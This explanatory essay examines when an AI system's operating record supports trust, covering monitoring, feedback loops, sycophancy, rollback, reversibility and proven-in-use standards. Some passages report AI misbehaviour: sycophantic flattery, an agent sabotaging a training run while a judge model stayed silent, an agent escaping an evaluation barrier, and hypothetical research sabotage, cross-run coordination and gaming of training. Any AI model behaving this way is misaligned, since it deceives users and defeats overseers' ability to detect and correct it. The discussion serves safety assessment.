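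Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. In 2024 another Michigan team, Kamran and colleagues, published a study of the earlier version. The model's AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. For predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, it did about as well as chance. Its predictions had apparently relied on tests and treatments that doctors ordered because they already suspected sepsis. An evaluation that ignores timing can therefore give a system credit for finding problems that people had already noticed.

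### Cases with no visible outcome

Suppose the company also lets the router close tickets that it classes as spam. Staff can report any spam that gets through, but they never see a genuine message that the router has closed. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which a system's decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. Lenders have the same problem because they learn whether the borrowers they accepted repay their loans, but not whether the people they refused would have. A selective record can even improve as the system gets worse. If the router starts closing every doubtful message, staff will see less spam even though more genuine messages go unanswered.

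The vehicle monitor that Salako and Muhammad describe has this problem whenever it intervenes. If it lets the car carry on, the next few seconds usually show whether that was right. But if it brakes and no crash follows, there may have been no danger, or the braking may have prevented a crash. Analysts have to use the logged data to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, including how other drivers might have reacted. The answer depends on their simulation and may not be definitive.

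The router's manager can remedy this more easily, by sending a random 2% of the tickets marked for closure to a person instead. The share of genuine messages in that sample is an unbiased estimate of the share among all the tickets the router would close. Doing the same with the vehicle monitor would mean ignoring some of its warnings on the road.

### Predictions that confirm themselves

Some systems change the outcomes by which people later judge them. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) analysed this problem for models that guide medical treatment, in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their main example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital uses a model to predict who will survive six months and reserves the treatment for those with the best prospects.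 Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond to it better.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. When everyone got radiotherapy, 70% of the first group and 50% of the second survived six months. Under the new policy, survival stays at 70% in the first group but drops to 30% in the second. The model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the patients it predicted would die now die more often. Anyone who monitored only its accuracy would conclude that the model had improved.

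A model's accuracy can also fall because the model has helped. If doctors give preventive drugs to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, and the drugs work, many of the predicted heart attacks will not occur. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a rise in AUC can indicate harm or benefit, depending on who got treatment before deployment and who gets it after. They also prove that if a model's predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies both before and after deployment, the model has not changed any outcomes and is therefore useless for deciding on treatment.

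Their proofs cover a simple setting, in which the model adds one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. In that setting, their simulations produced harmful self-fulfilling predictions even when treatment effects were not extreme. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar risk with ECMO, in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. If a model leads doctors to withhold ECMO from stem-cell transplant patients because few are likely to survive, even fewer will survive. Later improvements in ECMO might have saved some of them, but the hospital would never find out.

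*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests a possible remedy, giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This fails if doctors always follow the model, because it requires some uninfluenced outcomes, such as those of patients who were treated despite a poor prediction. A more direct check is to compare how patients fare with and without the model, ideally in a trial, instead of measuring how well it predicts.

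Routing can produce a simple version of the same loop. Suppose the billing team labels every ticket it handles "billing", and the company then uses these labels as the correct answers. If a ticket is wrongly sent to billing and nobody sends it back, it will count as evidence that the router was right.

### Approval and impressions

Users' approval is easy to collect and easy to mistake for correctness. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

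OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a sycophantic model update got through the company's checks. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a comparison on live traffic seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the release checks included no evaluation for sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against favourable results. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

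Part of the problem was that OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, which it believes weakened the training signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The live comparison also used user ratings as one of its measures, so it was not independent of the training. The detection-share formula treats an unnoticed error as a missing entry, so it does not account for a user who likes bad advice and clicks thumbs-up, which records a false success. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe the same pattern more generally, with sycophancy raising satisfaction scores while reliability falls.

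Observing the model in use did reveal the problem quickly. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the next two days. By Sunday it had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said that it will let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user metrics look good.

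People can also misjudge how much a tool helps them even when they have no wish to be flattered. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial at the AI evaluation organisation METR. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks, lasting two hours on average, in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools. The developers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed the tools had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

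The developers recorded their own time on each task, but they had no comparison while working, since nobody does the same task both with and without AI. A company that surveys its staff about an AI tool learns only their impressions, and in this trial the developers' impressions were wrong even about whether AI saved them time. The trial had only sixteen participants and used tools from early 2025, so it is better evidence about impressions than about current AI.

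METR (2026) has since published a follow-up that began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers took part, and their tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new recruits, the time saving was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged others. The tasks on which AI helped most were therefore likely to be missing, a problem much like selective labels, and METR believes the true time saving was larger.

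### Why people check less over time

The detection share can also change while the system stays the same. When 5% of tickets are misrouted, a clerk who reads closely will find about one error in every 20 tickets. At 0.1%, the clerk will read about 1,000 tickets for each error, and so has little reason to keep reading closely when other work is waiting.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated the effect in 1993 with volunteers in a simplified flight simulator. The volunteers supervised an automated monitoring system while doing two other tasks by hand. They caught far fewer of the system's failures when it was consistently reliable than when its reliability varied. When supervising it was their only task, volunteers caught almost all of the failures. This suggests that those with manual tasks had shifted their attention to them because they seemed to need it more.

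Dell'Acqua found something similar among professionals in a 2022 experiment in which 181 recruiters assessed job applications with AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one. They also spent less time on each application and were more likely to accept the recommendation automatically. Because the quality of the AI varied between people, the experiment does not directly show how one person's attention declines over months.

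When people check a system less, they notice fewer of its errors, so its record looks better than it should. Suppose an update halves the router's error rate from 4% to 2%, and the teams then check less and notice only 25% of misroutes instead of 50%. The noticed rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, which looks like a fourfold improvement. If the update had changed nothing, the drop in checking alone would have cut the noticed rate from 2% to 1%. A manager who sees the better figure might then decide that the teams can check even less.

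The router's errors tend to be noticed, because a billing clerk can hardly work on a login problem without realising that it isn't about billing. A clinician who approves recommended doses has to look for errors as a separate task, usually under time pressure. Planting errors among practice cases can show whether clinicians are still looking, and may also help keep them alert by making errors less rare.

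### What monitoring needs

Rao and colleagues based their NIST report on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. They found no settled standards for monitoring AI systems after release. The report sets no requirements of its own, but the obstacles it lists are a useful guide to what a company has to arrange.

Participants wanted performance baselines and thresholds for when a deviation should trigger a review. For the router, the manager could have staff check a random 300 tickets each week and start a review if they find 20 or more misroutes. If the true error rate is 4%, a sample will contain about 12 misroutes, and chance alone will trigger a review roughly once a year. If the rate doubles to 8%, each weekly check has about a five in six chance of catching it. The check does not depend on complaints, so it stays valid when the receiving teams stop paying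 attention.

Complaints are still worth collecting, but they can't replace the sample. Workshop participants warned that most people ignore automatic requests for feedback, and that those who respond tend to be unhappy. This is the opposite of the bias in OpenAI's ratings, and a company may not know which bias its own feedback has. Some effects also take months to appear, so someone has to follow a group of cases for that long. For the router, this might mean checking whether customers whose tickets were misrouted later cancelled their contracts.

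The report leaves open how often to check and whether the level of risk should decide this. Checking requires staff to read customers' messages, which raises privacy concerns, and their time is expensive. For a low-risk use, a weekly sample and a log of error types may well be enough. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that no general rule in the United States obliges organisations to monitor the AI systems they use, so the decision is often the company's own.

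Participants also said it is often unclear what should happen after monitoring finds a problem, or who is responsible for fixing it. In the support department, the manager could name one person who reviews each alarm and has the authority to send tickets back to human sorters.

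## What makes errors cheap to correct

By the time someone acts on an alarm about the router, the fault has already cost the company money. The loss equals the error rate times the number of tickets a day, the loss per error and the number of days before the repair. At the 4% error rate estimated from the sample check, with 1,000 tickets a day and a loss of $5 per misroute, errors cost $200 a day. If a bad update raises the rate to 20% and three days pass before the repair, the company loses 0.20 × 1,000 × $5 × 3 = $3,000, which is $2,400 more than it would lose in three days at the 4% rate.

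Halving any of these factors halves the cost, and another factor is often easier to change than the error rate. If staff check 300 tickets once a week, the average wait is roughly three days. If they checked 43 tickets a day instead, the work would be the same, but they would usually find a 20% fault within a day, and it would cost about $1,000. The manager could still combine the week's samples to look for smaller faults.

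Quick repair helps less with the dose recommender. If it had the same fault and the hospital repaired it within an hour, about eight patients would already have received wrong recommendations.

### A formal definition of low stakes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, formalized this reasoning in 2021. He considered a system that makes T decisions in a row. The largest loss that any one decision can cause, compared with the best alternative, is ρ (rho), which includes the decision's later consequences and assumes that all later decisions are good. The delay k is the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results.

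The goal is for the system's total outcome to fall short of an aligned system's by at most a constant multiple of ρk√T. An aligned system is one that does what its developers intend. A setting is low-stakes if ρk, the most damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with the total value at stake.

For the router, ρ is $5 and k is 3,000 tickets, so ρk is $15,000. This is five times the cost of the three-day fault because it allows for every ticket going to the wrong team. ρk also depends on the cost of the worst misrouted ticket, not the average. If a single misroute could lose the company a customer worth $2,000, ρk would be $6 million, even if such a loss almost never happened.

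Average performance is sufficient because the permitted total loss grows only with the square root of the number of decisions, T, so the permitted loss per decision, ρk/√T, shrinks towards zero as T grows. The system may do badly for a while whenever its inputs change, as long as the developers retrain it on the new cases. They don't have to foresee every unusual ticket, because a few mistakes can't affect the total much.

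The bound gives only a weak numerical guarantee for the router. If the unknown constant is 1, the permitted loss stays above $5 a ticket, the cost of misrouting every ticket, until the router has handled k² tickets. With a delay of 3,000 tickets, that is 9 million tickets, or about 25 years. With a delay of 100 tickets, or two and a half hours, it is 10,000 tickets, or ten days. The manager will learn more about the current error rate from the weekly sample, but the bound shows how much a short delay can help.

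Christiano's argument assumes a sound objective, so the developers must be able to score decisions correctly. If the company retrains its router on labels that count wrongly accepted billing tickets as correct, the router will keep making the same errors. The developers must also keep retraining the system while it is in use. The system must not be able to interfere with the retraining or do something irreversible before it is corrected. A company that repairs its router by hand also takes time to correct errors, but no theorem guarantees that its repairs will reduce them.

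The proof also requires a convex loss function. Such a function is shaped like a bowl, so a training method that always moves downhill will reach the lowest point. The loss functions of neural networks, including language models, are not convex. Christiano still expected a similar bound to hold in practice if training can easily find a good model, but said he would revise this view if experiments contradicted it.

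### A safety case based on debate

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has applied the definition to a much more capable system than the router. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case for an AI agent, which is a system that carries out actions itself. A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence for each step, why people should consider a system safe for a given use. The agent does research inside an AI company, and the paper considers the danger that it might sabotage that research, for example by faking results.

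The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, on a task that would take people one to two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the data centre. Since people may be unable to judge such work directly, the developers train the agent through debate. One AI system defends an answer, another challenges it, and the judgement of a person, or of a model that imitates one, determines their rewards. The safety case makes four claims:

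1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well, to the point where neither debater could gain much by arguing differently.
2. A system that plays this well is wrong in at most a small share of cases, ε′.
3. Continued retraining keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε, while the system is in use.
4. At an error rate of ε, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

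The low-stakes setting matters for the fourth claim. To defend it, Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent is trying to do harm and exploits every error that the training fails to prevent. They then compare the number of bad actions that sabotage would require with the number that the agent could take in one run. Suppose that a run consists of 10,000 actions and that ε is 0.1%. The agent could then take about ten bad actions, which is enough for sabotage that requires five but not for sabotage that requires 50.

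Several precautions are meant to keep the agent on the safe side of that comparison. The data centre has no outside connection, and resetting the data centre makes it harder for the agent to continue a plan from one run to the next. The company also trains a separate version of the model to check the finished paper through repeated debates, and uses the paper only if it passes every time.

Buhl and colleagues say the argument fails in high-stakes settings. The fourth claim is false there by definition, because a few errors are enough to cause disaster. The third also fails, because retraining after the first serious error would come too late. Developers would need some other assurance that the system will not behave well in training and badly in use. One suggestion is to apply debate to possible actions before the agent takes any of them, but the researchers are far from confident that this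 would work.

They do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind, even for low-stakes settings. A major gap is that nobody knows how to show that a system did not avoid certain strategies during training to keep developers from reinforcing them. The argument also requires more than a field record, because developers have to establish the first two claims before they deploy the agent.

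### Undoing actions and limiting their reach

A company can also design a system so that its errors do less damage. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX* that people often find it easier to judge an action's result than to check the action beforehand, especially when a language model has proposed it as code. They compare this to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe, but accept that checking the process may be better for an audit report. Checking afterwards is reasonable only if the user can undo the action or knows that the possible damage is limited.

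One system for running an AI assistant's actions offers two kinds of undo. A language model can write a command to reverse each action, but the command isn't guaranteed to work. Alternatively, the system can keep earlier versions of files, or hold a database change open until the user approves it. This makes reversal more dependable but slows the system down or takes up storage. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reliably undone, so the system limits the risk by restricting which services the assistant can reach. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but refuse the assistant access to a bank account.

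The button for returning a ticket lets people undo the router's errors, which keeps the usual loss at $5. The router can't issue refunds, and this limit on its reach keeps ρ from rising to the size of the largest refund.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, classify AI agents' actions by what it would take to recover from them. The earlier state can be fully restored only if someone saved it, whoever made the change can reverse it without help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. They applied the scheme to 536 tools that agents can use, such as commands for editing files or sending messages. The support-desk examples below are hypothetical.

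| Class | What recovery takes | Support-desk example | Number of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading a ticket | 333 |
| Restorable | Putting back the saved state | Changing a label that nobody has read yet | 31 |
| Compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Sending a ticket to a team that forwards it for $5 | 18 |
| Hard to recover | Human help, an outside process or unlimited effort | Locking a customer's account | 39 |
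| Irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Emailing one customer's details to another | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change anything, 57% are classed as irreversible. These labels are drafts made with AI assistance and may be too lenient. When Sufi reviewed a sample, also with AI assistance, 75 of the 148 ratings matched the labels, 67 were more severe and six were less severe. The counts do not measure how often agents use each tool.

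Delay can help with some irreversible actions. *Cordon* (2026) distinguishes local changes, which software can roll back, from external effects such as messages, which it must delay, audit or compensate for. For example, a support system that holds outgoing replies for ten minutes gives staff time to stop a bad one.

### Limited releases and rollback

Undo reverses a decision, whereas rollback replaces a faulty version of the system with an earlier one. Rollback stops new errors but does not repair old ones, so staff would still have to deal with the 600 tickets misrouted during the router's three-day fault.

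A company can limit the number of misrouted tickets by giving a new version of the router only a small share of the traffic. Google's *Canarying Releases* explains that engineers cannot find every defect in a release until real traffic reaches it. They compare the part of the service that gets the change, called the canary, with the rest. Google's automated service for this comparison, described in *canary analysis* (2018), checks only whether the canary is meaningfully worse, so a new router that misrouted 20% of tickets would pass if the old one did too.

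If the faulty version handled only 5% of the router's tickets, three days of errors would cost $150 instead of $3,000. This saving can disappear when the fault is small. The manager needs about 700 to 900 tickets from the new version to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the misroute rate from 4% to 6%. A full release supplies them within a day, while a 5% release takes two to three weeks, but about 15 to 20 extra tickets are misrouted either way. A limited release therefore helps most when the fault is severe or when people check for faults on a fixed schedule.

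Rollback can be automatic only if software detects the fault, which seems to be harder for generative AI than for other services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that, at Microsoft, people rather than automated monitors detected 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other services. The generative AI incidents also took 72% longer on average to bring under control. Engineers working to tight deadlines favoured quick measures such as rollback. Automatic rollback would sometimes withdraw a healthy release, because 11.0% of the generative AI alerts were false alarms, compared with 3.8% for other services.

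Rollback also takes time, about a day for GPT-4o. A company that counts on correcting errors quickly should rehearse the whole procedure and time it.

### Actions that only look reversible

Restoring the state from before an agent's action can erase work that other people did afterward. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file, someone else then edited it, and the software restored the copy saved before both edits. This erased the other person's work every time. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit if the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file unchanged if they were on the same line. In a similar test, undoing the creation of a database table deleted a row that someone had added later. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so anyone who simply compared the two states would have counted the loss as a perfect recovery.

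An agent can also do harm by trying again after an apparent failure. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) studied cases in which a server carries out a command but the confirmation gets lost. If the command was to renew a subscription, an agent that repeats it may charge the customer twice. Without a fault, the agents succeeded in 83.5% of trials. When the researchers introduced a fault into the trials that had succeeded, the agents recovered in 46.7%. Agents that simply retried produced duplicate effects in 53.3% of their trials.

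One remedy is to attach a unique key to each command so that the server can recognise a repeat. This prevented duplicates in three test tasks, but the servers in the other nine did not support it. The main experiments used two small, freely available models, so these rates do not describe the best current agents. Tests with commercial models, however, showed the same gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault. A field record gathered while everything was working may therefore provide very little evidence of how well an agent recovers from faults.

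Developers also have to decide what an agent should assume about unfamiliar tools. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that assumes a tool has no side effects if it cannot find an action to compensate for them. During a rollback, that system could ignore a leaked email. Waghmare and Sufi's software treats unknown tools as irreversible by default, which is safer but means asking people for approval more often.

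Many agents cannot reverse their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories between tasks, calls rollback the rarest capability and found that the ability to undo external effects, such as payments, is even rarer. When there is an undo button, users may trust it too much. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a display that shows users which steps a rollback cannot reverse before they start it.

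### Losses to other people

The estimate of $5 per misroute covers only the company's staff time. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 daily tickets are in Portuguese and the router misroutes half of them. Those ten errors cost the company $50 a day and add one percentage point to the overall error rate, so the manager may see no problem. But Portuguese-speaking customers reach the wrong team half the time, and some may be unable to complain in a language the staff understand.

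The assessor has to decide whose losses to include in the formula ρk, which works with any choice. The manager could estimate the customer's loss as well as the company's, count errors separately for each language, and set a limit for each. The weekly sample would contain only about six Portuguese tickets, so staff would have to check more of them.

Legal liability gives companies some reason to consider other people's losses. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) argues that liability comes too late unless it leads the company to adopt preventive controls. A fine might lead the company to set better permissions next time, but it does not stop the agent from taking the harmful action that led to the fine. In DeBardeleben's view, the trust placed in a system should depend on what it can change and how hard those changes are to undo.

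### Small harms that add up

The router's ordinary errors cost $200 a day, or $73,000 a year, and retraining may not remove this kind of loss. Buhl and colleagues therefore give a second version of Christiano's bound, O(ρk√T + ρε′T), whose second term accounts for the errors that remain after training. That term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, and for the router it is the $200 a day. The company can accept this loss if the router saves it more, but someone has to add up the losses to know whether it does.

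Some accumulated harms are harder to add up. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change would have to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. AI could still do great damage there if people did not understand the combined effect of those steps. Making each decision low-stakes slows such damage and gives people time to respond, but it does not limit the total.

DeBardeleben gives the example of an agent that rescues failed physics simulations. It might loosen a numerical tolerance or switch off a diagnostic so a run can finish. Each step can look reasonable, but together they may hide evidence that the simulation is wrong. DeBardeleben recommends that someone other than the agent review the whole sequence of actions to see whether their scope is growing and whether people can still reconstruct and undo the agent's work. The debate-based safety case has a similar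 weakness, because its checks might miss statements that are true but subtly misleading.

### One fault in many copies

If a vendor supplies the same router to 1,000 companies of the same size, one bad update can affect them all. In three days the copies make 3 million decisions, so ρk is $15 million, and a 20% error rate costs $3 million. Each company loses only $3,000 and may reasonably consider that small, so the vendor has to count the decisions of all the copies together.

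When many customers use the same system, faults can also be corrected sooner, because one customer who notices a fault can alert the vendor to a problem that affects everyone. This requires someone to check for faults and report them, which hardly anyone did with Epic's sepsis model. If 1,000 companies use the system, the vendor can also update ten of them first, so that a severe fault shows up before it reaches the other 990.

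Copies of a more capable agent might combine their errors deliberately. In the hypothetical research example, a single run with ten bad actions could not carry out sabotage that required 50, but five coordinated runs could. Resetting the data centre makes communication between runs harder. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset, and that runs of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

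Adding a second model as a checker may not solve the problem, because it may have the same blind spots. DeBardeleben cites simulations by the AI company Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and an AI judge with the same objection did not report it.

Barriers can also fail. In July 2026 an agent in an OpenAI security evaluation escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to DeBardeleben, Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. OpenAI had told the agent to attempt advanced attacks and had relied on the barrier to contain them. If a use is low-risk only because a barrier limits the damage, the company needs to test the barrier, since a record of tasks that never challenged it is not evidence that it will contain the system.

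## When a good record stops applying

After three months, the router's manager might have a record of 90,000 tickets and a good estimate of the error rate. The record covers one version of the router, sorting one company's tickets, from the customers who wrote in during those months. If any of these changes, the record may be poor evidence of how the router will handle the next ticket.

Researchers who assess self-driving cars divide records finely for this reason. Salako and Muhammad use the term "operational slice" for a fixed set of conditions, such as version 5.2 of the software driving in a city on a dry day, at a junction with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second. A car driving outside that speed range is in a different slice. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems with physical bodies, likewise warns against assuming that evidence from one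 configuration, set of tasks or environment still holds after a material change. But something is always changing, and a company that discarded its record each time would never build one up, so it needs to know how much of the record still applies after each kind of change.

### A new version

Vendors often change a model without changing its name. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. Both versions are no longer in use, and accuracy on one narrow task is weak evidence of overall quality. Still, by summer, anyone who had tested the model on that task in March had results for a system that no longer existed. OpenAI's sycophantic update similarly changed GPT-4o within days.

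The old record can still count if there is good reason to believe that the new version is no worse. Suppose the manager is 95% sure that the old router's error rate is below 5%, and 90% sure that the new router's rate is no higher than the old one's. The new router's rate can exceed 5% only if at least one of these beliefs is false. The chance of that is at most 5% + 10% = 15%, so the manager can be at least 85% sure that the new router's rate is below 5% too. A longer record of the old router can reduce only the 5% doubt about the old router, so this argument can never guarantee more than 90% confidence.

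The manager also has to take the old version's record into account when forming the second belief. If the old version has handled three million cases without an error, a new version has little room to improve on it and could easily be worse.

Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference to handle such changes, using partial beliefs about how the failure rates before and after the change are related. Their method applies to a new version of a vehicle's software or to the same vehicle in a new environment. It is more refined than the calculation above, but it still needs an assumption that the change did no harm and a probability that this is true. The developer's intent is weak evidence for that assumption, because developers nearly always intend updates as improvements, as OpenAI did with the update described above.

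For the router, the manager can test the assumption with little effort by running both versions on 3,000 old tickets. Where they choose the same team, they are both right or both wrong, so staff need to check only the disagreements. If the versions disagree on 90 tickets, and the new one is right on 60 of these, the old one on 25 and neither on five, then the new version makes 35 fewer errors, a gap too large to explain easily by chance. The manager should still read the 25 tickets that only the old version got right, because if most of them concern one product, the update has made routing worse for that product's customers. A hospital would learn very little about lethal doses from the same comparison, since 3,000 old cases would probably contain no lethal recommendation from either version.

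### New users and new inputs

A good record can also stop applying while the software stays the same. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) describes a fault in the Therac-25 that appeared only when an operator entered an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds. The fault had been in the software from the start, but operators needed practice before they could type fast enough to trigger it.

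Conditions changed more abruptly for Epic's sepsis model in 2020. Wong and colleagues counted its alerts at 24 American hospitals before and after the first COVID-19 cases arrived. The hospitals had cancelled operations and had 35% fewer patients, but alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert on a given day went from 9% to 21%. Some of the new patients were very ill, so not all the extra alerts were errors. But a nurse who had learned in 2019 what an alert usually meant could no longer rely on that experience.

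Hospitals often lack the data to notice slower changes. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 692 AI-based medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved. The documents for only 62 of them (9%) included a prospective study of the device's performance after release.

When only the mix of cases changes, the old record may be enough to predict the new error rate. The router misroutes half of its Portuguese tickets, which make up 20 of the daily 1,000. If it misroutes 3% of the others, it makes about 39 errors a day, a rate of about 4%. After the company launches in Brazil, 200 of the daily 1,000 tickets are in Portuguese. The router now misroutes 100 of these and 24 of the others, so its error rate rises to 12.4%. A manager who had kept separate counts for each language could have calculated this before the launch. The manager could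 not do the same for Spanish tickets, because the router has never handled any.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose winter record must support its use in the same city in summer. Adverse conditions make up 14% of winter driving situations and 9% of summer ones, so the assessor is 90% confident that the car fails no more often in summer. The assessor is also 80% sure beforehand, for each season, that the car fails in at most 1 situation in 10,000, and wants to claim that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 in summer.

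After 200 summer situations without a failure, the guaranteed confidence in the claim is 84.4% if there is no winter record and 89.9% if there is a record of 1,000 failure-free winter situations. Those 1,000 situations replace only about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off as the winter record grows. The figure of 120 is only an illustration, because it depends on the chosen beliefs and the paper omits the proof of its theorem. On a city's behalf, I would also be slow to accept the 89.9% if summer brought many cyclists and the winter record included few.

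### A nearby task

An AI system that does one job well may do a similar job badly, though people tend to assume otherwise. In a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants who could use GPT-4 worked faster and better on many ordinary consulting tasks. But on one business problem, chosen because it lay beyond the model's abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. The problem did not look obviously different from the others, so users had little warning.

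GPT-4 is obsolete, and a current model might well solve that problem. But there are newer examples of uneven ability, such as the *UndoBench* agents, which were much better at completing tasks than at recovering from faults. Konrad and colleagues conclude that permission should be given for a particular use rather than for the model.

If the support department also let the router mark tickets as urgent, a record of 90,000 correctly routed tickets would not be evidence that it could do this well. The router could send a gas leak report to the right team but fail to mark it urgent, and the report could wait there all weekend.

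### People who adapt

The 3/n ceiling applies only if cases arrive without regard to how the system will handle them, which stops being true once people learn what it does. If customers discover that the word "outage" gets a faster answer, they will start using it in tickets about forgotten passwords. Fraudsters have a stronger incentive to experiment. Even if the router makes errors on only 1 in 10,000 ordinary tickets, someone who finds wording that fools it can send that wording 500 times.

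In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. The company already had a good record with a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, which some 40 million people used in China. Within a day, a group of users worked together to make Tay post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it. Peter Lee, a Microsoft executive, wrote afterwards that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. Millions of friendly conversations with XiaoIce in China were weak evidence of how Tay would behave with a different public, including users who were trying to make it misbehave.

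A manager can limit this problem by watching for sudden changes in the mix of tickets and by restricting what the router can do. Fooling the router would be worth much more to a fraudster if the router could issue refunds.

### When safety standards accept past service

Engineers had to decide when an old record applies long before companies used language models. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for road vehicles, both allow a component to qualify as "proven in use", so that a good service history can replace some of the development evidence the standard normally requires. IEC 61508 grades safety functions from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and ISO 26262 grades them from ASIL A to ASIL D, with SIL 4 and ASIL D the strictest.

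Schäbe and Braband explain why a service history can be evidence about software. Software does not wear out, and its faults are there from the start. Its failures look random because its inputs are random and occasionally trigger a fault. If the faults are rarely triggered and independent of each other, and the pattern of inputs stays the same, the failures approximately follow a Poisson process, which means they occur at a constant average rate regardless of the time since the last one. A number of failure-free hours puts an upper limit on the future failure rate only under such conditions.

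A good record applies to a new use only if the old and new environments are similar and the components are too. Someone must also have observed and recorded every failure and all the time in use. If engineers fix a bug, they usually have to treat the result as a different component, even though the fix was meant to make it safer.

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), a specification for reusing old software, is stricter still. It allows the claim only for safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 and 2. The software must run on identical hardware and receive the same combinations of inputs, with the same relative frequency, as in its earlier use. The 61508 Association's *Technical Guide Proven in Use* (2023) adds that the user needs a formal system that collects reliability data and separates dangerous failures from safe ones.

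*Definition of COTS integration for SW and HW* (Lisner, Peikenkamp and colleagues, 2014) says that automotive rules require a component to run for at least 12 million hours without a safety-related incident at ASIL A, and 1.2 billion hours at ASIL D. If a car runs for 400 hours a year, 1.2 billion hours is 3 million car-years. Even this is lenient in one respect, because ISO 26262 requires only 70% confidence, as Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* points out. That makes the ceiling on the failure rate after n incident-free hours about 1.2/n instead of 3/n. At 95% confidence, ASIL D would take 3 billion hours. The company must also analyse every change to the component's design, implementation, configuration or surroundings, and still test how the component works inside the new vehicle.

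The Therac-25 never had a good enough record by these standards. Schäbe and Braband estimate that it had given about 50,000 treatments before the first overdose. Even if each treatment counted as an hour of operation, that would be a sixth of the 300,000 failure-free hours required for SIL 1, the lowest level.

Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, uses an invented example to show how a long enough record can still mislead. A temperature sensor has run for over half a million hours in 100 installations without a dangerous failure. The temperature in those plants is normally about 100°C. When it occasionally jumps to 500°C, the operators shut the plant down, which restarts the sensor's software. A new customer's plant reaches 500°C for a few hours every day and keeps running, which the sensor's specification allows. But the supplier has had to replace some supporting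 chips, and the new ones produce bursts of error messages in the heat. After a few bursts the error log overflows and the sensor stops. It now fails about once every two weeks, although safety integrity level (SIL) 1 permits an average of less than one dangerous failure every ten years.

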